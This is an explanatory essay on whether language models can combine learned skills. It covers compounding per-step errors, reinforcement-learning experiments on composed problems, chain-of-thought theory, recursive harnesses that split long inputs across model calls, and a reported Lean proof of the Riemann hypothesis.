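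Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a network handles a relation directly if it learned to represent that relation well from its training text, and otherwise works in steps. On this view, a network can learn "film to director's birth year" as a single relation, although people would describe it as two. A network with such a shortcut can answer without using what it learned about directors, and might fail on a film for which the shortcut gives the wrong year. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test this, so the link between how a network reaches an answer and whether it succeeds on new combinations is still a guess.

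A visible intermediate answer also doesn't prove that the network reuses its parts. The network computes the opposite of a word on the way to the Spanish translation, but it may use different weights when the opposite is the whole question. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe work by Biran and colleagues (2024), who found that the two steps of a factual question take place in different layers and at different words. Biran and colleagues also proposed an intervention on the internal representations that corrects failures, so some errors seem to depend on where in the network a result becomes available. The small transformers with the letter substitutions may have had the same problem.

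### How small errors add up

A model that writes out its steps can apply the same skill repeatedly, so depth matters less, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and no later step repairs a mistake, then all T steps succeed with probability pᵀ. At 99.5% accuracy per step, a model completes 100 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time.

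| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to a given level. With 99.5% accuracy per step, that chance falls to one half after about 138 steps, and with 99.75% accuracy, after about 277. A model whose accuracy falls at this rate on longer problems combines its steps well and is limited only by errors in individual steps. Falling accuracy on longer problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can't combine skills, unless accuracy falls faster than per-step errors would cause.

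Accuracy may well fall faster, because the steps inside a long problem can differ from the single steps a model practised. He and colleagues, whose dependency graphs describe which steps need which results, proved a bound that separates the two effects:

probability of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single-step questions from training, and C measures how well those questions cover the long problem. C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of the expected number of times a situation comes up in a correct solution to its frequency in single-step training. When a 100-step problem has the same mix of situations as the training questions, C is 100. With an error rate of 0.5%, the bound is then 50%, somewhat above the 39% that independent errors would produce.

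Poor coverage can make C very large. Suppose one in 1,000 single-step questions involves a list of more than twenty items, and a model gets all of those wrong and all the others right. It scores 99.9% on single steps but fails every long problem in which the list grows past twenty items. Coverage is even worse for problems where several branches of a calculation are ready at the same time. Single-step questions never include this situation, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee that the model can handle it.

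Accumulated slips don't explain every failure in long solutions, either. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested four reasoning models from early 2025 on mathematics problems of increasing size, and accuracy fell from near-perfect to zero. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to problems that asked for the rank of a matrix, the share of the written reasoning that was calculation dropped from about 65% to below 40% as the matrices grew, and guesses about the answer took its place. The remaining calculations were more often correct than those on small matrices. About 38% of the wrong responses at the easiest level had contained the right answer before the model abandoned it. The independent-error formula doesn't describe the shift to guessing or the abandonment of right answers.

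### Practising one skill at a time

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization or a close variant. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

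Sun and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching the two skills in each pair separately. The model became much better at most of the individual skills. Its accuracy on one type of geometry problem rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. But in most settings it improved little or not at all on problems that needed both skills in a pair.

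The problems were combinations of an unusually demanding sort. In one setting, training covered the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, and the test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, for example

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

The polynomials factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1. The only real root of the first is 1, and the real roots of the second are 2 and −2. A solver that applied its two skills in turn, finding the roots and then looking for common ones, would wrongly conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. Sun and colleagues designed their test problems so that running one skill after the other wouldn't be enough. The solver has to recognize that the idea of a common divisor carries over from numbers to polynomials.

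The two pairs that gained most, by 7.5 and 15 points, involved conceptually similar skills. Replacing one skill in a pair with a related one reduced the gain, and replacing both often eliminated the gain or turned it into a loss. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on separate skills teaches the model patterns specific to each skill.

He and colleagues found much the same on problems that need no such insight. They used operations on data structures, which programs use to organise information. A single-skill question might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed question would also ask it to delete the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on either single-skill or composed questions, with problem sizes from 5 to 10,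 and tested it on sizes up to 30.

Training on single operations transferred poorly to more complex tasks. It brought marginal gains on sequences of insertions and little or none on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. The hardest case was building a segment tree, whose construction splits into branches that merge again. Every version of the model was almost perfect on the single steps, but after single-step training, accuracy on the whole construction dropped quickly to near zero as the problems grew. So the model's weakness there was in combining the steps.

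### Practising combinations

In He and colleagues' experiments, training on composed questions substantially improved the model on long sequences of operations and left it about as good at single operations as a model trained only on those. The same pattern appeared in two models from other developers and in a small trial with requests to call software tools. Both kinds of training ran for the same number of steps, which somewhat favours composed questions, because a question with eight operations contains eight times as much practice as a question with one. Extra practice can't explain the segment tree results, though, since the single steps were already easy.

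Even after composed training, accuracy on segment trees fell sharply as the trees got larger, and performance improved only modestly on tasks that required skills absent from training.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran the cleanest test of whether a model can learn to combine skills in general. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing vowels or doubling every character, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. To first teach Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters what each function does, they showed it the definitions and collected its correct solutions. They then trained it on those solutions with the definitions removed from the prompts, so that it had to rely on the names alone.

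They then split the functions into two sets, applied reinforcement learning to problems from one set, rewarding only correct final answers, and tested the model on the other. When each training problem contained one function, accuracy reached about 90% on test problems with one function but stayed below 25% on those with two and near zero on those with three or more. When each training problem contained two functions, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on test problems with three functions and from 1% to about 15% on those with four. Since the test functions never appeared in this stage of training, the model must have learned something about combining functions that doesn't depend on which functions they are.

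Before this training, more than half of the model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the composition, for instance by computing only one of the functions. Afterward, it made no such mistakes; it parsed the problem correctly and most often failed by misapplying a single function.

Accuracy still fell faster than compounding predicts. In one comparison, the trained model solved 64% of two-function problems, which corresponds to 80% per function. At that rate it should have solved 51% of three-function problems, but it solved 27%. A likely reason is that some functions lengthen their input, so the next function can receive a longer string than any in the single-function training, where strings had three to ten characters. One function wraps every character in brackets, which turns ten characters into fifty.

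The training method also mattered. Yuan and colleagues had the model generate solutions to the same two-function problems and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, which teaches by imitation and never penalizes wrong attempts. The resulting model solved only 15% of two-function problems and never more than 2.6% of three-function problems. Similarly, He and colleagues found that supervised training on written-out solutions did well on problems of the sizes used in training but much worse than reinforcement learning on larger ones.

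Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. They point out that the trained model's advantage over the original shrinks as both get more attempts per question. Yuan and colleagues saw this on problems with one or two functions, but with five functions the advantage grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

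The ability also carried over to Countdown, a different kind of task in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 35% of three-number Countdown puzzles if it had practised combining string functions, and about 17% if it had not. A model that had practised combining string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

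Ordinary mathematics problems give a similar result. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, chained existing problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The second asks the solver to simplify an expression that contains the number 1. The combined version replaces the 1 with a variable Y and states that Y is 6 less than the answer to the first problem.

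Xu and colleagues started from the observation that a model soon runs out of useful problems. Within 50 training steps, their smallest model solved more than half of the training problems on all eight attempts, and the share settled at about 75%, so three-quarters of the set no longer taught it anything. Chaining made the same problems hard enough to be informative again. After training on two-part problems, models also did much better on three-part ones:

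| Qwen3 model | Three-part accuracy after training on single problems | After training on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion (mixture of experts) | 58% | 78% |

Two controls show that the benefit came from the dependence between the parts. When Xu and colleagues trained the smallest model on pairs of problems placed side by side in a prompt without chaining them, it averaged 24.8% on standard tests, compared with 28.1% after training on single problems and 30.3% after training on an equal number of chained ones. Supplying the result of the first part in the prompt brought no benefit either.

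The jump from 40% to 69% is less dramatic than it looks, because small improvements on each part compound over three parts. If the parts succeed independently, accuracy per part has to rise from 74% to 89%. The figures don't show whether the model got better at solving each part or at carrying a result forward. The model also solved 40% of the three-part problems before it had practised chains in this way, presumably because its pretraining text contained a lot of multi-step mathematics. Training on single problems can also improve performance on chained ones. In another of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, reinforcement learning on ordinary problems improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 2.3 points on a set of problems and by 6.6 points on chained versions of them.

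### Longer problems and unfamiliar shapes

In most of these experiments, harder problems had more steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown number puzzles to test extra length and new combinations separately. The models trained on puzzles with three and four numbers. The smallest model then found a right answer at least once in 32 attempts on 68% of new puzzles with five numbers and 41% of those with six. This is a generous measure, because it counts a puzzle as solved even if the other 31 attempts are wrong.

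To test new combinations, the researchers removed from training every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a four-number extension of it. The model still learned to use these forms where they fit. Before training, it could write such expressions but hardly ever did so for the right puzzle, even with 512 times as many attempts.

The shape of the solution mattered more than its length. For example, one way to make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6 is 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4). To write this from left to right, the model has to commit to dividing 6 by something before it has worked out the divisor. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it proposed solutions that divide one number by an expression in the other three, 77% when the three-number expression came first, and 88% when two numbers stood on each side. Park and colleagues call this difficulty a lookahead bottleneck.

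They looked for the same effect in a model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Some proof steps split a goal into two parts. In the examples used to train the model before reinforcement learning, 35% of these splits left the larger part for last, compared with 29% of the splits the model made after reinforcement learning. This shift is in the expected direction, but the model from before reinforcement learning wasn't available, so they used its training examples as a stand-in for its behaviour.

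### Why the results seem to conflict

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) present the strongest challenge to Yuan and colleagues in *Select and Improve*. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols standing for the numbers. In the chained version, the answer to one part is used in the next. For example, a two-part problem in ordinary numerals might be 5x = 5 and y + x = 1, which gives x = 1 and then y = 0.

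One version of the model learned only from worked solutions to single problems, while the other also learned from worked solutions to two-part problems. Both were then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part solutions improved substantially. The other did not improve at all, although it had the skills each part required. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning extends an ability to combine skills but doesn't create one. They noted the tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues, whose model had learned only single functions before reinforcement learning.

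Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs of functions, which their model sometimes solved if it had many attempts, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with problems of at least three parts. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about a third of the time, which gives the model something to learn from. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups contain a success. With 1,024 training problems, that is about eight groups on each pass through the data. The lack of progress in the second experiment may therefore reflect starting problems that were too hard, and training first on two-part problems might have been as effective as using worked solutions.

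Other explanations are possible. The model was about a fifth the size of the one Yuan and colleagues used, and twenty passes over 2,048 solutions in a rigid format may have left it less able to answer in other ways. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a result closer to Yuan and colleagues' view. After reinforcement learning, a transformer solved held-out problems it had rarely solved beforehand, even when given far more attempts. But it was pretrained on chains of elementary steps, so it had already seen one step follow another.

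Put side by side, the experiments agree better than their conclusions do:

| Study | Skills taught before reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Single functions | Three functions | Almost none |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Two functions | Three functions | 5% to about 30% |
| Sun and colleagues | None beyond the original model | Each skill separately | Both skills in one problem | Mostly little or none |
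| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single problems | Three to five parts | Three to five parts | None |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single and two-part problems | Three to five parts | Three to five parts | Substantial gain |
| He and colleagues | None beyond the original model | Single operations | Sequences of operations | Little or none |
| He and colleagues | None beyond the original model | Sequences of operations | Longer sequences | Substantial gain |
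| Xu and colleagues | None beyond the original model | Two-part problems | Three-part problems | 40% to 69% (smallest model) |

Models gained when some stage of training included combinations they could at least sometimes get right, and gained little when training kept the skills apart. Yuan and colleagues explain Sun and colleagues' result the same way, since nothing in that training rewarded the model for combining skills. This probably isn't the whole explanation. Feeding one function's output into another is a general habit that a model can learn from any pair of functions, but extending common divisors to polynomials takes an idea specific to that pair of skills, which practice with other pairs may not teach. Nobody has yet trained a model on some of Sun and colleagues' combinations and tested it on the rest.

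The results support the critique's premise that a single learner may not be able to combine the skills it learns, since models that had mastered each skill often failed to put them together. But the results count against the stronger claim that only a modular design will fix this. An ordinary transformer learned to combine functions it had never combined before, after practice with other functions and with no reward for the intermediate steps. It learned to do roughly what Chang and colleagues assigned to a separate controller.

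### The Riemann hypothesis

All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and their tests are short. A much larger step has come in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's language model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used his own computer checks to confirm both that proof and a version of only 76,000 lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann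 Hypothesis* (November 2026).

No proof existed, so no training text can have contained one. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for more than 160 years, so by any ordinary measure it is harder than the problems with known answers that developers train their models on. The critique therefore can't be taken to mean that a general model is unable to contribute to something much harder than its training tasks.

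The proof is much weaker evidence about how the model did it. Any correct proof in Lean is built from reusable earlier results, whatever produced it. So we can't tell from the proof whether Claude's network uses the same parts each time it needs the same technique, or holds many overlapping copies, as the small networks with two separate adders did.

The proof is too long for the model to have written it in one uninterrupted run without checking. At 99.5% accuracy per line, the chance of writing even the short version without a mistake would be about 1 in 10¹⁶⁵. For an even chance, the model's error rate would have to be no higher than about one in 110,000 lines. Lean rejects a faulty step as soon as someone runs the check, so errors don't compound, and a model that is allowed to retry can keep trying until the step passes.

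A person also did part of the work. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Choosing an approach to a proof largely means choosing how to divide it into smaller problems, which the critique expects an undivided learner to find difficult. How much of the division came from Alpöge and how much from Claude matters a great deal for the critique, but the finished proof doesn't record it.

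One success also doesn't establish a success rate. Other famous problems, including P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, were still open in late November, according to a Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof might depend on techniques that had appeared only separately in Claude's training text, or on combinations that were already common there. The studies with string functions could distinguish these cases because the experimenters had made up the functions and knew exactly which pairs the model had seen. Doing the same for Claude would require searching its training data for earlier texts that use the proof's techniques together, which only Anthropic can do.

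## What changes when the task is split up outside the network?

Pruthi and colleagues' small transformers could handle unseen sequences of letter substitutions only when they wrote down the string after each substitution. Writing moves part of the work out of the network and into text it can read back. In newer systems, a program around the model also divides the task and controls what text each call to the model receives.

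### What a written step adds

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of work for each token it produces. Suppose the task is to track five cups through a series of shuffles and report the final arrangement. If each layer merges neighbouring shuffles in pairs, 8 shuffles take three layers and 128 take seven, so any given network runs out of layers once the series is long enough. The task is easier if the network writes down the arrangement after every shuffle, because each token it writes goes back in as input and starts another pass through all the layers. Each new entry depends only on the previous arrangement and the next shuffle, so a longer series just requires more entries.

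*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on this kind of problem, with 8 to 128 shuffles drawn from a set of 60. Transformers that wrote out the arrangements solved every length, but erasing the written work just before the answer reduced their accuracy to chance, or one in 60. Transformers that never wrote anything down did well on short series and failed on longer ones, though those with more layers could handle longer series before failing. Erasing the chain of thought also lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. Some of that drop may reflect the unfamiliar situation, since these models had learned to answer after a finished chain.

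Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth that rounds its numbers to a fixed precision can, with T written steps, compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps don't let it compute anything more. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, used a simplified model of attention to prove how many steps several problems require at minimum. For multiplication and finding a median, the number has to grow at least in proportion to the input's length, according to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026).

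The theorem about T steps shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task that, if a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer of fixed depth can solve without written steps. Several written procedures, some efficient and some long-winded, earn a high reward on this task, and the training data influence which one the model learns.

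### Why less text can be better

A long chain of thought also gives the network more text that can mislead it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using nested expressions modulo 10 such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 6, and adding 1 gives 7. They trained two six-layer transformers on the same worked solutions. One read the whole calculation so far, while the other read only the current subproblem. For double(2), a program outside the network started a new text and passed back only the answer, 4.

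Training used records of up to 595 tokens.

| Length of the record, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Accuracy, whole record | Accuracy, current subproblem only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2–2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3–5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Guessing would get 10%. The first transformer had the capacity to do better. Yang and colleagues proved that a transformer reading the whole record can pick out the current subproblem and apply the same rule with only a constant factor more parameters. On new expressions like those in training, the first transformer caught up once it had enough data. But other rules may fit the training records too, and some are simpler. For example, if the outermost step in every training expression added 0, copying the last intermediate value would always give the right answer, and a learner biased toward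 simple rules could learn to copy instead of add. A network that can't read the intermediate value at that point can't learn to copy it.

A learner that reads only the current subproblem and solves it correctly in training will also solve it correctly inside any larger problem. This guarantee doesn't cover subproblems absent from training. That fits the drop in the last row, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

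In the earlier paper *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved that every computable problem can be divided recursively so that each part needs exponentially less text at a time than one continuous chain. Like the theorem about T steps, the proof doesn't show how a learner can find the division.

### One document, 321 calls

A harness is the program around a language model that decides what text each call to the model receives and what happens to the output. Many harnesses keep a running record of everything the model has written and every result it has received, and pass on the whole record at each turn. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, introduced a harness that keeps the input out of this record:

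1. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It gives the model, called the root, only a few facts about the input, such as its length.
2. The root writes code, and the harness runs it. The code can search the input, cut it up and call a language model on any piece, inside a loop if necessary.
3. The results stay in variables. The root receives only what its code prints, and the harness cuts off long printouts.
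4. The root keeps writing code until it stores a final answer.

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) includes a complete run of such a system. The input was a list of 6,374 general-knowledge questions, about 618,000 characters long. Each answer falls into one of six categories, such as a person, a place or a number, but the list doesn't give the categories. The task was to say whether the category "human being" was more or less common than "entity".

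| Turn | What the root's code did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Printed the first 500 characters | The layout of the file |
| 2 | Split the text into lines | Lines with the header still mixed in |
| 3 | Extracted the question from each line | A list of questions |
| 4 | Called the model on five questions | Sensible labels |
| 5 | Called the model 319 times on up to 20 questions each, then counted the labels | 1,442 "human being", 568 "entity", and six with an invented label, "country" |
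| 6 | Called the model on a few test questions | Labels as expected |
| 7 | Added "country" to "location" and compared the counts | "More common", which was correct |

During training, the root had solved a shorter version with 787 questions, using nearly the same program and 41 calls. With the longer list, the loop ran more times, but each call still received about 20 questions and the root still read a few short printouts. Zhang and colleagues call such a run locally in-distribution, meaning that every call is of a familiar kind although the task as a whole is new. They require only that the model can reliably handle text like that in each call, not that the exact text occurred in training.

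They also give a bound on how much performance such a system can lose on new tasks:

score on new tasks ≥ M − e − M × r − s

Here M is the best possible score, e is the shortfall on the training tasks, r is the change in the root's choice of programs, and s is the change in how well the same programs work. If M is 1, e is 0.05, r is 0.1 and s is 0.05, the score is at least 0.8. The bound separates failures in choosing programs from failures in the programs themselves, but it doesn't predict that r and s will be small.

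The calls don't have to label every question correctly for this kind of task. On the long lists, about 84% of their labels were correct, so around 1,000 of the 6,374 were probably wrong. Scattered mistakes partly cancel when a program counts the labels, whereas a single wrong step in a long sum usually makes the answer wrong.

### Short training, long tests

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model, on short versions of six kinds of task. They then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The plain model received the whole input as text, while the recursive one worked through the harness. These are the scores on the long versions, out of 1, for models trained on all six short tasks together:

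| Task | Test length relative to training | Plain model, before → after training | Recursive model, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a particular passage from a long text (MRCRv2) | 64× | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| Following links in a list (GraphWalks) | 2–8× | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| Mixed questions on English texts (LongBench-Pro) | 8× | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
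| Counting unlabelled questions by type (OOLONG) | 8× | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| Listing pairs of users by question type (OOLONG-Pairs) | 4× | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Finding the accepted answer among many (Ada-LEval) | 16× | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

The two most impressive rows, GraphWalks and MRCRv2, are the weakest evidence about combining a model's skills, because ordinary code can solve those tasks. In a published GraphWalks run, the root never called the model and found the answer with a one-line text search, which works at any length. A version of the harness with Python but no model calls also did well, scoring 0.84 on GraphWalks and 0.56 on MRCRv2. It scored 0.00 on OOLONG, which requires understanding each question.

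The plain model was also at a disadvantage. The MRCRv2 tests run to millions of tokens, far more than it can normally process, so the researchers had to extend its input limit artificially. OOLONG-Pairs is a fairer comparison because its 32,000 tokens fit easily, and the recursive model's advantage there is large. But the researchers told the plain model to answer directly and switched off its extended reasoning, so it had little opportunity to write out hundreds of labels before answering. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of written steps from the benefit of dividing up the input.

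A second set of experiments changed the subject matter between training and testing. In one, the model trained on ranking 300 tweets by how well they matched a description, such as veiled accusations against a Gulf monarchy, and was then tested on ranking 300 conversations between people and chatbots by a different description. In a published pair of runs, the root used the same program for both tasks. It made a separate call to score each document from 1 to 10, then sorted the results. The recursive model transferred best in all three of these experiments. The model in the table, which had not trained on either ranking task, also improved on the conversations, from 0.07 to 0.19, while the plain model went from 0.04 to 0.08.

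Transfer was weak when the tasks had no obvious solution in common. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the six short tasks raised the recursive model's average from 15.3 to 22.3 out of 100. The plain model scored 22.6 with no extra training, so the harness had lowered this model's score and the training only brought it back to about the same level. With a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, the harness helped even before training (46.1 with it, 30.5 without), but training on short tasks added only 2.4 points.

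To do better, Zhang and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, study separate examples from each benchmark and write a program that could solve it. Claude then invented practice tasks with different content that the same program would solve. For three of the benchmarks, the practice tasks used prepared answers in place of calls to the model, so that the root could learn to manage calls with less compute. Qwen3.8-27B learned by imitating about 8,000 successful root runs on these tasks, plus some runs of individual calls. The trained model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5, which is 12.4 points (26.9%) above the original model in the same harness. It made at least one call in 97% of its runs, up from 43%. Performance did not change on the benchmark that requires searching about 100,000 web pages.

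### The controller and its modules

The recursive language model has the same main parts as Chang and colleagues' learner from 2018.

| Part | Compositional recursive learner | Recursive language model |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A recurrent network that reads the whole current expression | A language model that reads the question, its own code and short printouts |
| Modules | Small networks that learn alongside the controller | Calls to a language model, and ordinary Python |
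| Input to a module | Three symbols, or each symbol separately | Any text the code passes on |
| Intermediate results | The partly reduced expression | Variables in the Python session |
| What one decision covers | One step | A loop with any number of steps |
| Source of the decomposition | Learned, within a window and curriculum that people chose | The root's code, guided by instructions and practice tasks from people or another model |

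Two of these differences help with longer problems. The 2018 controller had to read the whole expression, so a longer problem gave it an input unlike any in training. The root's input hardly changes with length because the document stays in a variable. The 2018 controller also needed 99 correct decisions in a row for a 100-term sum, whereas the root needed seven turns for 6,374 questions, so errors had far fewer chances to build up.

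The modules differ even more. In these experiments, the root and the calls used the same weights, so nothing had to specialise and no module could take over the others' work. Chang and colleagues' reducers started with no knowledge of arithmetic, while the language model could label questions before this training began.

### Who did the splitting?

Supporters of the critique can take these results as confirmation. With similar training, the same network barely improved on long inputs when it received them whole, but improved a great deal when a program gave it pieces. Yang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their work on arithmetic. Even if a general network could represent the right rule for problems outside the training range, it may not learn that rule unless something restricts what it reads.

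The results can also be read as evidence against the critique, because a single undivided network served as both the controller and the modules. It wrote the code, checked the samples and labelled the questions. People designed much of the rest. The standard instructions tell the root to plan before it acts, to delegate long reading to other calls and to send those calls in batches of about 20. When Zhang and colleagues removed the advice on planning and delegation, results were similar on five of the six tasks, but on MRCRv2 the model learned a method that didn't carry over to long inputs. The detailed advice therefore mattered less than the basic arrangement of variables, code and fresh calls, which people had also designed.

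The 2025 paper by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab measures more clearly what people contribute. On a benchmark of long problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% by itself, 50.6% in the recursive harness, and 65.6% when the researchers added hints on how to divide each kind of problem. Without hints, the harness greatly improved its logic and chess scores but lowered its mathematics score from 26% to 5.6%. With hints, the mathematics score rose to 32%.

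The two readings disagree partly about what counts as the learner. If the learner is the whole system, one organised around subproblems did get further, as the critique predicts. If it is the network, an undivided network could carry out the subproblems and often write a suitable division of the task, but could not do the whole task in one piece. Neither reading has much support on tasks that nobody had divided in advance. When Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller model on about twenty families of real tasks, it averaged 31.6 on six of the harder benchmarks, compared with 27.1 after training on the six short tasks and 31.0 after training on Claude's practice tasks.

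### Where the pieces still fail

Rewarding only the final answer can teach a model to split a task badly. Another harness, Pi, lets the model hand work to helper agents. In one training run on the 787 questions, the model asked a helper to count the lines labelled "numeric value", although the lines had no labels. The helper reported 12 for that category and 1 for the other, and the resulting answer happened to be correct. On the list of 6,374 questions, the model made the same requests, received the same two numbers and gave the same answer, which was now wrong. These two runs were the most alike of the six pairs that Zhang and colleagues published, so repeating a procedure from training does not ensure a correct answer if the procedure was faulty to begin with.

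Planning also gets harder as tasks grow. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, in settings such as websites and databases. As tasks needed more steps, planning mistakes and lost information became the main causes of failure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that adding components around a model doesn't consistently make it more reliable.

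Errors in the pieces can cancel the benefit of splitting a task further. In the 2025 experiments, Qwen3-Coder scored 48% on OOLONG when its code could call the model, and 26% when those calls could also write code and make further calls. It often made syntax errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them. GPT-5 made fewer syntax errors and improved slightly with depth.

Even a system that can solve each part may fail to keep the parts separate. Zhang and colleagues picked 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and chained them in random groups of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If successes were independent, the model would complete about 90% of the chains. It completed 55%, working through all four tasks in one growing context. When given a hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it completed only 47%. After training on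 examples of passing tasks on, it completed 77.5%.

Complete separation has a drawback, because a call that receives only the current state can't detect that an earlier one went wrong. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied a puzzle in which two rows of n counters have to swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave the models the correct strategy and had them make each move in a separate call. This usually worked better than one long answer, but it broke down on larger puzzles because the errors were concentrated on a few moves that a model got wrong more than half the time. A majority vote over repeated calls can't fix such a move. If a model makes the same mistake 60% of the time, a vote among 11 calls is wrong about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 calls about 98%.

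Their remedy restores some of the context. When repeated calls disagree about a move, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the method combines the predictions. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 counters a side in 76% of attempts, whereas fully separate calls had stopped working beyond 11 a side. The extra text made some easy moves slightly less accurate, so the method uses it only where the calls disagree. If every call makes the same mistake, the method accepts the wrong move without looking ahead.
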